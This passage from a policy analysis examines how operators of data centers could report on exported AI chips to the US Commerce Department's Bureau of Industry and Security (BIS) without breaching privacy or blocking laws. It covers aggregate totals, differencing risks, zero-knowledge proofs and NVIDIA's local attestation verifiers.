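An agreement would need more careful drafting to satisfy the GDPR. The EDPB accepts that an agreement can provide both the legal basis for disclosing personal data and the basis for transferring it abroad, provided it includes enforceable rights for the people concerned, limits on passing the data on, and independent supervision. In mid-2025 the EDPB knew of few agreements that let a foreign authority request data directly from private companies, and its example was a protocol to the Cybercrime Convention that was not yet in force. Negotiators could avoid much of this work by keeping names out of the attestation reports.

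The host country has to join the treaty, however. A treaty among the United States, Britain and Japan would not authorize anyone to inspect racks in Zurich. It would not protect an operator in Shanghai either, because Decree 835 covers the measures of foreign states, and the Chinese government could treat the treaty's inspectorate as acting for those states.

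## Aggregated reports

The Shanghai inventory names no individuals, but the operator would still break Chinese law by giving it to BIS without approval. The operator could reduce the report to totals, such as "Germany 1,024". This works very well under privacy law because it is hard to identify a person from a total. But laws that protect the state often make no exception for totals, and a large enough total can be more sensitive than any single entry in the inventory.

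### Totals, codes and anonymous information

Aggregation replaces individual records with a figure for the whole group, such as a count, a sum or an average. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable living person. Most, but not all, aggregates are anonymous.

A pseudonymous log replaces host names with random codes but still has one line per server. Whoever keeps the key can trace the line for Julia Weber's server back to her, even if the recipient cannot. A total has no line for her server, so the key could not link the total to her.

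The EU's privacy regulators first planned a single set of guidelines on pseudonymisation and anonymisation but now cover them separately, according to Stalla-Bourdillon's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (2025). The newer text, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is a draft adopted on 7 July. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026) reports that it was open for comment until 30 October, so its wording may still change. Once final, it will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Companies that found their data anonymous under the old opinion need not repeat the assessment.

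### The three EU tests

The 2014 opinion asked whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The draft keeps these tests under new names:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no combination of values that is unique to one person. A separate utilization log for each server fails if a single person uses one of the servers, because no two logs are alike.
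- No Linkage: nobody can match a record in the data with a record about the same person elsewhere. The doctoral student's log fails if her bill shows the same start and end dates.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data, and could not come from general knowledge.

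Data that passes all three tests is safely anonymous. Failing one only means that the company has to look more closely. If the average GPU in Frankfurt is busy 60% of the time, someone might guess that the student's server is too. The average still passes, because the guess would be just as good if her server had been left out.

An entry such as "Germany 1,024" hardly needs the tests, because it describes chips rather than people. The only identifiable person in the report is the manager who signs it, and even that name is unnecessary if BIS accepts a company key instead.

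### What two totals reveal together

The EDPB warns that aggregates can still expose individuals. In its example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both documents can work out the sixth engineer's salary, €70,000, by subtraction, which statisticians call differencing.

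Now suppose the operator reports every week, and the German total falls from 1,024 chips to 896, a drop of 128 chips, or 16 servers. A trade magazine has reported that a carmaker rents 16 servers in Frankfurt. The carmaker has cancelled its contract, and the operator has switched the servers off until it finds another tenant, so they no longer answer challenges. The totals don't include customer names, but a rival who sees both can guess that the carmaker has dropped its project.

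The GDPR does not protect the carmaker, because it is a company. The operator may still have breached a confidentiality clause, and Article 32 of the Data Act could apply if a foreign authority demanded the totals. Only someone who knows about the 16 servers could make the guess. BIS is better placed to do so than the magazine's readers, since it expects exporters to keep files on how foreign data centers check their customers.

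Ordinary changes of tenant do not cause this problem, because the GPUs stay in their racks and keep responding. However, the operator can cause it by leaving out individuals' GPUs as a precaution. Individuals rent three of its Frankfurt servers, which hold 24 GPUs. If the operator excludes these, it reports 1,000 GPUs, and the total rises to 1,008 when the student cancels. Someone who knows that she is one of the three renters may then learn that she has left. Counting her GPUs with all the others protects her better.

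The same mistake is possible in Mumbai, where the operator can keep NVIDIA's agent off a ministry's 16 servers but still list them in the inventory. Anyone who holds both reports can remove the 896 GPUs in the telemetry from the 1,024 in the inventory, which leaves the serial numbers of the ministry's 128 GPUs. To hide which GPUs are the ministry's, the operator would have to keep the agent off some ordinary customers' servers as well.

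A promise by BIS not to recover underlying figures by subtraction would help only a little where the data concerns individuals. In its draft, the EDPB does not count a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, and it cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motive. It also lists foreign intelligence agencies among the parties whose abilities may matter, and these agencies may not be bound by the laws that restrain others. The draft therefore makes it risky to ignore what a foreign agency could find out.

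### What the remedies cost a verifier

Statisticians have several ways to stop people from learning too much by subtraction, but each makes the total less useful to an official looking for stolen chips. BIS knows from its own records that Frankfurt should have 1,024 GPUs. Suppose it wants to notice if one eight-GPU server disappears.

| Remedy | What readers see when the carmaker's servers are off | What the verifier loses |
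|---|---|---|
| Exact weekly total | 1,024, then 896 | nothing: one missing chip shows within a week |
| One total for five operators of the same size | 5,120, then 4,992 | which operator has the gap |
| Rounding to the nearest 100 | 1,000, then 900 | any loss of up to 74 chips |
| Rounding to the nearest 500 | 1,000, then 1,000 | any loss of up to 274 chips |
| Random noise, typically about 100 either way | two figures whose difference could easily be 0 or 250 | a missing server, for about 12 years |
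| Exact quarterly total | 1,024, then 896, or no change if the servers are back on | up to 13 weeks |

Pooling several operators' counts can enforce a minimum group size. Statistical offices commonly withhold a business total that covers fewer than three companies, because with two, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A minimum number of customers would not help in Frankfurt, because the operator may have fifty customers behind each total but only one behind the change. With five operators in the total, a reader can't tell whose customer has left, unless the carmaker is known to be the only customer with 16 servers. A missing server still shows as a fall from 5,120 to 5,112, but BIS then has five companies to question. Competitors are unlikely to show each other their counts, so NVIDIA or a trade association would have to add them up.

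Rounded totals reveal theft much better at some sites than at others. A thief who knows the rounding rule can take nine servers from a site with 1,024 GPUs without changing its total to the nearest 100. At a site with 951 GPUs, the theft of two chips would lower the reported total from 1,000 to 900.

Noise is a random number that the operator adds to the total. If the operator adds the same number every week, readers can cancel it out by subtracting one report from another. If the operator draws a new number every week, readers can average the reports. Over *n* weeks, the typical error of the average shrinks from 100 to 100/√*n*. After three weeks it is about 58, and the loss of the carmaker's 128 chips is more than twice that. For the stolen server's eight chips to stand out equally well, the error has to fall to 4, which takes 625 weeks, because a gap 16 times smaller needs 256 times as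 much data. The noise would therefore hide the theft for years but the customer's absence for only a few weeks. A manager could also hardly swear to a total that the operator has deliberately made inaccurate, so BIS would have to agree to the noise beforehand.

Longer reporting intervals can sometimes distinguish idle servers from stolen ones, because idle servers usually get a new tenant and come back, while stolen ones don't. A quarterly total can therefore leave out the carmaker's departure and still record the theft. But the theft may go unreported for up to three months, which is long enough to move a server almost anywhere.

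The easiest remedy is for the operator to switch on idle servers for the count, just long enough to answer a challenge. The verifier loses nothing by this. The count would still miss servers that the operator sells or moves abroad, but BIS would ask about those anyway.

Even when an operator reports an exact total, BIS doesn't receive the chips' signatures, so it can't check whether the operator counted the same GPU in both Frankfurt and Riyadh, or counted honestly. BIS would again rely on paperwork, and forged paperwork was the reason for chip attestation.

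### When the total is the secret

Aggregation usually helps protect privacy, since, as the EDPB's rule of thumb has it, many identification techniques work less well on averages and other statistics than on individual records. It doesn't help when the law protects information about the group itself. The serial number of one GPU in Shanghai reveals only that China has that GPU, but the total for every data center in China would show how much American computing power its AI companies can use. A yearly series would show how quickly that stock was wearing out under export controls, and average utilization would show whether the companies had computing power to spare.

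The risk that aggregated reports would reveal China's total computing capacity is easy to exaggerate, because China's industry ministry publishes its own figures and BIS already knows how many chips it has licensed for China. Smuggled chips are unlikely to be reported, so a count of verified chips would mainly add how many still work. But it would also let Washington check part of the official Chinese figures, and a government may be willing to publish a number but not to have a foreign agency audit it. One operator's 1,024 chips would contribute very little to such a count. The concern is much more serious for NVIDIA's portal, which could be used to count chips across the whole country.

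Smaller totals can also be sensitive if they concern the state directly. India's older cloud terms contain no obvious exception for totals derived from a government project, and if a Saudi ministry classifies the size of its computing, the total itself is classified.

### How China grades derived data

Under the grading standard GB/T 43697-2024, data can become important data by "reaching a certain accuracy and scale", according to the English version of its opening clauses in Code of China's *GB/T 43697-2024 Data security technology* (2024). Core data has high coverage or accuracy, large scale and a certain depth. A count of one private cloud's GPUs hardly reaches the scale of important data, but a count of the nation's GPUs might.

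The standard also has an annex on derived data, which is data that someone has produced by processing other data. Totals, averages and masked lists all belong here. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance, while the annex on recognizing important data is normative. The rules for derived data go back to a 2022 consultation draft, which the law firm Han Kun summarized. Under the draft, derived data starts at the grade of the original data, and the company then adjusts the grade:

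- It can go down for masked data, for labels, and for merged data that identifies people or things less clearly.
- It goes up for statistics on the characteristics or movements of large groups, and for merged data that results from analyzing a lot of information of many kinds.

For the private cloud in Shanghai, the inventory is general data, so the total starts as general data too. There is no reason to reclassify it, because "large groups" most naturally means groups of people, not a set of 1,024 GPUs. For an operator of critical infrastructure, the inventory may be important data. If so, the total also starts as important data, and the operator has to argue for a lower classification. Replacing serial numbers with codes gives it a decent argument.

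A database that combined locations, utilization and firmware from many Chinese operators would come much closer to qualifying for a higher grade. According to Han Kun, the draft also called for a new grade when data sets are merged and their old grades no longer fit. NVIDIA would merge the data in California, where no Chinese official can grade the result, so regulators would more likely respond by grading each operator's data more strictly before it leaves China.

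Chinese regulators have already put statistics on a data export list. In the car section of the Beijing Municipal Government's list, the entry on charging networks also covers statistics on stations and vehicles. Other entries cover traffic flows that reflect the state of the economy, and data that would reveal military sites once aggregated and analyzed. A similar entry for data centers would also cover totals.

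In official statistics, Chinese law recognizes the usual privacy reason for aggregating data. Article 28 of the Statistics Law, as quoted in the National Data Administration's 2025 rules for a survey of the country's data resources, forbids anyone to disclose survey data from which a reader could identify or infer a single respondent. This protects companies that answer government surveys, but it does not permit a company to send its own totals abroad.

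### Totals under the laws on foreign authorities

The laws against handing information to foreign authorities protect different things, and a total helps only with some of them.

| Law | Does a total avoid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 | yes | it covers only personal data |
| Data Act, Article 32 | usually | a total rarely contains a protected secret, unless subtraction exposes a customer |
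| France, Article 1 | usually | the information must be able to harm essential national interests |
| France, Article 1 bis | no | it covers economic and technical information sought as evidence, even if harmless |
| Switzerland, Article 271 | no | it restricts official acts on Swiss soil, whatever they find |
| Switzerland, Article 273 | usually | it covers only trade and manufacturing secrets |
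| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | no | it covers data of every grade stored in China |
| China, PIPL, Article 41 | yes | it covers only personal information |
| China, Decree 835 | no, after an official determination | it forbids helping with the foreign measure in any way |
| India, rule 15, once in force | yes | it covers only personal data |

Sending less information makes no difference under laws that depend on who asks for it and why. If BIS opens a case about missing GPUs in Marseille, a count of 1,016 GPUs is evidence that eight are gone. In Shanghai, the total is itself data stored in China once the operator saves it on a server there.

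The operator might try to avoid Article 36 by sending the inventory to its own office in Singapore, which would count the chips and pass the total to BIS. On a literal reading, the total was never stored in China, but the list still is, and a Chinese official could reasonably regard the total as the same information in a shorter form. The authorities have published no guidance on this. The operator would also need a lawful way to send the list to Singapore. The only total that clearly avoids the problem is one that uses no Chinese data, such as the number of chips on the American export license. BIS already has that number, but it shows only how many GPUs went to Shanghai, not how many are still there.

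## Zero-knowledge reports

With an aggregate report, BIS has to trust the operator's total, because it can't see the chip signatures behind it. A zero-knowledge report would let BIS check the count without learning any serial numbers. European privacy law hardly restricts such a report. Chinese, French and Swiss law may still restrict it, since some of their rules apply to any answer a company gives a foreign authority, however little the answer reveals.

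### How a proof can reveal only its conclusion

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The EU's privacy regulators use essentially this definition in the EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025).

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and her colorblind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

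The game has the three properties that *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024) lists for every such proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, the prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, apart from a tiny chance of luck.
- Zero-knowledge: the verifier learns only whether the statement is true.

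Computers usually do this without the back and forth. In a common type of proof, the zk-SNARK, the prover writes the statement as a set of equations and sends one short file showing that it knows values that satisfy them. *Emission Impossible* (2025), which proposes such proofs for companies' claims about their carbon emissions, compares this single message to a digital signature.

### A proof for the 1,024 chips in Frankfurt

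The operator, NVIDIA and BIS could build the Frankfurt report in five steps:

1. NVIDIA lists the public keys of the 1,024 chips licensed for Frankfurt. It hashes each key, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. The structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is a commitment to the list: changing any key would change it. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten neighboring hashes are enough to show that a given key is on the list.
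2. BIS publishes one random number for December, the same for every chip.
3. Each chip signs the number together with its firmware fingerprints. A landmark server in Frankfurt times the reply and signs a receipt for it.
4. The operator's software produces a proof that it holds 1,024 valid answers to the December number. The proof also covers the conditions that every key is on NVIDIA's list, every firmware version is an approved one, and every reply arrived within the time limit.
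5. BIS runs a short program on the proof and the public values, which returns a yes or a no.

| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| the commitment to the list | the chips' keys and serial numbers |
| the date and the random number | each chip's signed answer |
| the licensed country and the time limit | IP addresses and exact reply times |
| the approved firmware versions | which version each chip runs |
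| the threshold of 1,024 chips | any customer or workload |

The proof cannot locate chips more precisely than the timing measurements it relies on. A limit of 5 milliseconds shows that the chips are within 750 kilometers of Frankfurt, which does not prove that they are in Germany. The French border is roughly 130 kilometers away, so a single landmark would need replies within about 0.8 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signing. Alternatively, several landmarks could time each chip, if the area where their circles overlap lies entirely inside Germany.

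To stop the operator from using one chip's answer twice in the same report, the proof has to show that the 1,024 keys occupy 1,024 different positions on the list. NVIDIA can stop the operator from counting a chip in both Frankfurt and Riyadh by putting each key on only one country's list. With a single worldwide list, each chip would have to compute a one-time tag from its secret key and the month's random number. A chip counted twice in December would produce the same tag both times, exposing the duplicate, but nobody could match its December tag to its January tag. Digital currencies prevent double spending in a similar way. GPUs don't offer such tags today, so separate lists are easier.

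How much the proof hides also depends on what BIS already knows. If the list has 1,024 chips and 1,024 answered, anyone who holds the list knows that each of them answered. At present BIS probably couldn't conclude this about individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's license and export records show quantities and end users, but not what is currently in a building. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Secretary to set up a record of every exported chip. If the Secretary does so, BIS could have the serial numbers too, in which case the proof would protect only the addresses, firmware versions and reply times.

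### Earlier schemes that hide the device

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that signs statements about the machine. If it always signed with the same key, every website or company that checked its signatures could recognize the machine. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a solution called direct anonymous attestation. An issuer gives each TPM a credential once, and the TPM then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a credential from that issuer. Even the issuer cannot tell which TPM it is. A verifier that needs to count devices can ask for a pseudonym, which stays the same for that verifier but looks unrelated to the pseudonyms that others receive.

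The TPM standards include this scheme, so there is an established way for a chip to prove it belongs to a group without revealing its identity. Intel used a related scheme for SGX, the protected area in some of its processors, but retired that service in 2025 in favor of certificates that identify the individual platform. Data center customers seem to care more about easy verification than about hiding which server they rent.

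Property-based attestation hides a device's configuration rather than its identity. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces it to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who pointed out that a program's fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show how it behaves. Researchers later designed protocols in which a machine proves that its configuration is on a list of acceptable ones without revealing which. A GPU could use this method to prove that it runs firmware without known flaws while hiding the exact version, which attackers can read in ordinary evidence. But someone still has to inspect every configuration on the list, and only NVIDIA can easily do that for its own firmware.

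### What exists for AI chips, and at what cost

Nobody appears to have built the complete Frankfurt report, but researchers have designed most of its parts. Virtual TPM certificates often reveal the cloud region. To avoid this leak, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests, but does not implement, a zero-knowledge proof that uses a Merkle tree to show that the certificates belong to an approved provider. According to the paper, the main difficulty is likely to be persuading cloud companies to publish the necessary lists. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials* (2026) turns an Intel SGX attestation into a zero-knowledge proof that a blockchain program can check, for use with the EU's digital identity wallets.

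Location is harder to prove. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical construction for proving a statement about a position without revealing the position. One of its examples is a proof that a GPU is operating in a US data center. The prover responds as if it were at every possible location, encrypting its real answers and sending dummy messages for the rest, so the timing doesn't reveal where it is. It also commits to its true position and later proves a statement about it.

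The construction needs a prover with quantum hardware to resist several cheats working together, though all the messages can be ordinary data. Without extra assumptions, cooperating cheats can always fake a position in a protocol that uses only ordinary computing. This impossibility result doesn't rule out timed challenges for GPUs, because it assumes that the cheats can share all their secrets. A chip whose key cannot leave it is a form of trusted hardware, which Girish and colleagues list among the ways around the problem. But their construction hides the position only from verifiers that follow the protocol, and a landmark run by an unfriendly government might not follow it.

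Timed location checks without the zero-knowledge part are closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald class them as "novel", meaning export control officials don't use them yet, but believe officials could start within about a year.

The computation required is unlikely to prevent a monthly report. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), verifiers can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, and nearly all the computation goes into producing it. Imamura considers general-purpose proof systems impractical for heavy tasks such as building software or auditing code with AI, because the computation grows with the complexity of the statement. The Frankfurt statement is much simpler. Each chip needs about three signature checks (for its answer, for the certificate of the key that signed it, and for the landmark's receipt) and ten hashes. For all 1,024 chips, that makes about 3,072 signature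 checks and 10,240 hashes, which an ordinary computer could do in seconds. Proving them in zero knowledge takes many thousands of times more work, but as a rough guess, one of the operator's GPUs could still do it in hours.

Proofs about what the chips compute are much further away. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews twenty hardware accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs, and only three have reported tests on a machine learning model, in each case an older type used mainly for images. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which a trusted data center reruns part of the work and reports only whether the operator declared it correctly. That data center would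 need access to the code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

### The remaining trust in NVIDIA's keys

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* emphasizes that the security of a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics instead of trust in a chip vendor. In a chip report, this is true only of the calculation, because the inputs are signatures that can be trusted only because NVIDIA has certified the key behind them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces the chain of five certificates from a GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists this dependence on the vendor's keys as one of the limits of NVIDIA's scheme.

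If NVIDIA certified a key that belonged to no chip, or a thief copied a key out of one, the software would turn the false answer into a valid proof. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers extracted signing keys from the protected areas of current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack did not extract keys from GPUs, but it shows why an operator with physical access to its machines is hard to trust.

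Zero-knowledge proofs make a copied key harder to notice. An auditor who reads inventories could spot the same serial number in two cities, but one who receives only proofs could not, unless the chips produced one-time tags. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends generating the key pair on the chip itself and keeping the public half in a registry. NVIDIA's list could serve as that registry. BIS may be content to trust a registry run by an American company, but China would have much less reason to do so in a treaty.

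### What European regulators have said about such proofs

European authorities encourage zero-knowledge proofs but have never declared that using one takes a company outside the GDPR. They have dealt with the question in three settings.

The EDPB's statement on age assurance recommends making approaches such as zero-knowledge proofs available when an age check could pose high risks to people's privacy. It also treats being "over or under a certain age" as an attribute of a person, which a website may collect only if it needs it. So if the website can identify the visitor, the answer "over 18" is personal data even when the proof hides the date of birth.

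Under the preamble to the EU's 2024 regulation on identity wallets, member states should build privacy-preserving technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs into the wallets, so that a shop or office can check that a statement about a person is true without seeing the data behind it. Here too, the statement is about the person who presents it.

The EDPB's most detailed technical guidance is on blockchains, shared databases that are hard to change. Some blockchains use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the parties to a transaction. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the data that replaces the hidden identifiers may still be personal data. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) describes these proofs as possible complementary techniques if they have been carefully tested and validated. It kept the requirement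 to combine them with other safeguards and rejected requests to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

The Frankfurt proof is easier to assess than these cases. It covers 1,024 machines that a company owns and contains no fact about a person, so the proof itself is not personal data for BIS or anyone else. A proof about one customer's server could be personal data. For example, the statement "All eight GPUs rented by customer 17 are in Frankfurt" relates to the doctoral student if BIS can find out that she is customer 17.

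One-time tags, if chips had them, would resemble the replacement identifiers in the blockchain guidelines. The operator could link the student's eight tags to her, so they would be personal data for the operator, though probably not for BIS. The GDPR still applies to the work in Frankfurt, where the operator's software processes answers from her GPUs to make the proof. But the operator sends none of those answers abroad, so the transfer rules don't apply.

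In a summary of its 2025 draft on blockchains, the EDPB (2025) notes that once a company deletes the original data, the remaining cryptographic proof cannot identify anyone. The operator could also delete the chips' answers after making the December proof, since the proof stays valid without them. In Mumbai, though, it would have to keep them if they fall under India's 180-day log rule.

### Is a yes or no answer data or information?

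Article 3 of China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A proof is an electronic file that records that 1,024 licensed chips answered from China. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the record to be human-readable.

The Shanghai operator needs approval under Article 36 before it gives a zero-knowledge proof to BIS, just as it does for an inventory. The file looks like random noise, and by definition a reader learns from it only that the statement is true, but that statement is information BIS wants. The proof also gives BIS more than the bare total in an aggregate report, because BIS can check it. A ministry official would be unlikely to accept that an answer stops being data because BIS can check it.

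Data grading is more favorable to the operator. A proof that identifies no chip, address or firmware version gives the operator the strongest possible case for a lower grade under China's guidance on derived data, so the rules on exporting important data should rarely block the proof.

Since anyone can check a zk-SNARK, the operator might also post the proof on its website instead of sending it to BIS. Article 36 depends on who receives the data, and a public web page has no specific recipient. But if the proof responds to a random number that BIS issued, and the page exists for BIS to read, an official applying Article 36 could easily treat the posting as a submission to BIS.

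A zero-knowledge report from Marseille can count as information under the French blocking statute, even if it only answers "yes". Article 1 bis covers evidence, which includes a witness's one-word answer, and a mathematical proof is unusually strong evidence. Article 1 will rarely apply to such a harmless answer.

If challenging chips in Zurich on BIS's behalf is an official act, Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code requires the operator to get permission, even if BIS learns only a yes or no. Article 273 is not an obstacle, because "yes, all our chips are here" reveals no tenant's secret.

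A yes-or-no answer can be very sensitive, depending on the question. Whether a pharmaceutical company rents GPUs in Zurich may be a trade secret, and whether a ministry rents them in Riyadh or Shanghai might be a state secret. Repeated answers can also reveal more than a single one. If one of the 1,024 chips is missing, BIS could identify it in ten answers by asking for a proof about half the list, then about half of the part that failed, and so on. The parties should therefore agree in advance on the exact statement to be proved and on how often BIS may ask for a proof.

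### Arguments from the wording and from the purpose

An operator that wants to send proofs can argue that a law's wording doesn't cover them. It can also concede that the wording does, but argue that a report with no sensitive content poses none of the dangers the law is meant to prevent. The table separates these arguments for proofs sent to BIS.

| Law | Does the wording still cover the proof? | Does the reason for the law still apply? |
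|---|---|---|
| GDPR, transfer rules | no, unless the statement concerns an identifiable person | no |
| China, exports of important data | only if the proof keeps the grade of important data | hardly, for one private site |
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | yes | yes, as far as it lets the state control cooperation with foreign investigators |
| France, Article 1 | rarely | rarely |
| France, Article 1 bis | yes, if BIS wants the proof as evidence | yes, since the state wants such requests to use official channels |
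| Switzerland, Article 271 | yes, if the challenge is an official act | yes, since the state reserves such acts for itself |
| Switzerland, Article 273 | no, unless the answer is a secret | no |

Zero-knowledge reports mostly avoid the problems posed by laws that protect sensitive content. Laws that protect a state's authority over its territory still apply, because a foreign agency is requesting the information whether or not the serial numbers are hidden. The proof only partly serves the purpose of Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. It addresses the danger that details of Chinese computing systems end up in Washington, but not Beijing's objection to companies answering American investigators without its consent.

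The purpose argument helps more with getting permission than with avoiding the need for it. In France, a proof with no names or serial numbers gives the SISSE, which reviews foreign requests, little reason to object. A Swiss department could more easily permit a monthly challenge than a visit by an American officer to open racks. In Shanghai, this is probably the operator's best argument, but it would fail if the justice authorities had declared the chip controls improper under Decree 835.

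### Network addresses, timing and missing proofs

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers the proof file but not the ordinary networks the operator uses to collect the answers and send the file. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines similarly note that apps and other intermediaries may see IP addresses even though the blockchain never stores them. If NVIDIA or BIS ran the Frankfurt landmark from abroad, it would see each chip's answer and address, which is much of what the proof was meant to hide. A neutral company inside the country could run the landmark instead and give its receipts only to the operator.

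Reply times can also leak information. A chip that takes a millisecond longer to reply than it did last month may have moved to another building or become busier. The proof can hide this by showing only that each reply met the time limit. The date the operator sends the proof is harder to hide. If an operator that reports on the third of every month waits until the twentieth in December, BIS will guess that something went wrong, so a fixed date with a generous margin is better.

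A missing proof reveals the most. Soundness means that the operator cannot prove a false statement, so if it sends nothing, BIS can infer that at least one chip failed to answer. Most such failures would be innocent. If each GPU is out of order 0.1% of the time, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that all 1,024 answer at a given moment is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%, so nearly two reports in three would fail without any theft. The operator could collect answers over several weeks so that repaired chips can answer too, or BIS could lower the threshold to 1,016. The lower threshold would make accidental failures very rare, but a thief could take one eight-GPU server without affecting the proof.

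Verification regimes tend to treat a failure to report as suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would be harsh on an operator in Shanghai whose government had ordered it to stop reporting, because BIS could not tell from a missing report whether the operator was obeying that order or the chips had been smuggled.

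To clear itself, the operator would have to show BIS which chip failed and why, with serial numbers, repair records and perhaps a workshop's address. An operator in Frankfurt could usually send these after removing any technician's name. An operator in Shanghai would again need approval under Article 36, and officials would be deciding whether to release detailed investigation records instead of a routine "yes" result.

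## Checking the chips inside the country and exporting only the result

Nobody has yet built the whole zero-knowledge report, but an operator can use simpler tools to keep serial numbers and firmware versions in the country where the chips are. It can run the verifier there and send only the verifier's conclusion abroad. This avoids conflict with most rules on exporting data, but the rules on answering foreign authorities still apply, and BIS has to trust a check it couldn't observe.

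### The passport and the background check

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes two ways to arrange such a check. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as general guidance rather than a formal standard.

In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the party that wants to know about it, which forwards the evidence unread to a verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier first and receives a signed result. It can then present that result to anyone without sharing the evidence, as a traveler shows a passport but not the birth certificate behind it.

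The passport model sounds like the one that keeps data at home, but it only fixes the order of the messages. If the passport office is in California, the evidence still travels to California. For the Frankfurt site, the border crossings look like this:

| Arrangement | What leaves Germany | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | evidence from all 1,024 GPUs | BIS, which forwards it to NVIDIA |
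| Passport, verifier in California | the evidence, and later the signed result | NVIDIA, then BIS |
| Passport, verifier in Frankfurt | the signed result, plus some requests for reference data | BIS, and NVIDIA for the requests |
| Fleet Intelligence today | evidence and telemetry | NVIDIA |

Fleet Intelligence uses a background-check model in which NVIDIA both verifies the evidence and receives the result. The agent sends the evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which, according to NVIDIA, returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service rather than to the GPU.

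Even a result can reveal a good deal. Birkholz and colleagues allow a result to be anything from a plain yes or no to a long list of facts. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is closer to the list, with the exact driver and firmware versions alongside the outcome of each comparison. For a Chinese grid operator, that list is nearly as sensitive as the evidence. The operator can't trim the list afterwards, because any change to a signed result invalidates the signature. The verifier has to produce and sign the short version.

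### What a local check still sends to NVIDIA

NVIDIA already has a verifier that runs on the operator's own machines. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool gives the local check as the default, and the tool can also save evidence to a file for later checking. The guide's sample evidence comes from a Hopper chip, the same generation as the Shanghai H200s, so this separate tool apparently offers attestation for those GPUs even though Fleet Intelligence does not.

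According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier still needs reference files and the status of certificates from outside. The reference files contain the fingerprints of approved drivers and firmware. The verifier checks the certificates' status because NVIDIA may have withdrawn one after a key leaked. Intel, whose attestation service can use NVIDIA's local verifier, also notes that it depends on NVIDIA for both.

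NVIDIA can see which driver version a site runs when the site requests that version's reference file. A certificate check reveals more, because each request contains an identifier of the certificate, as NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows, and a device certificate belongs to a single chip. If the Shanghai site checked its GPUs daily and stored no answers, NVIDIA would receive at least 1,024 of these requests a day. Anyone with the server logs could work out which chips exist, roughly where they are, and that somebody switched them on, which is most of the inventory report.

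According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-file service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify a GPU. NVIDIA says it will delete them once it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. A local check that uses this service therefore keeps its result in Shanghai but still exports data that identifies the chips.

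For customers with strict data sovereignty rules or no internet connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores the reference and certificate data on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. How much Trust Outpost hides from NVIDIA depends on how the operator updates it. If the operator asks about exactly the 1,024 certificates at the site, NVIDIA learns the same facts as it would without Trust Outpost, but less often. Downloading the reference files for every version and a complete list of withdrawn certificates is safer, because every customer's download then looks alike. The stored copy can go out of date, but an operator that reports monthly can refresh it on the morning of the check.

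### Offline mode and signed inventory reports

The Fleet Intelligence agent can also run without sending anything. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide describes an offline mode in which the agent writes its measurements to ordinary files on the site for a period the operator chooses. The guide mentions no signature on these files, so an auditor would have only the operator's word that nobody had edited them, which makes the mode more useful for repairs than for inspections.

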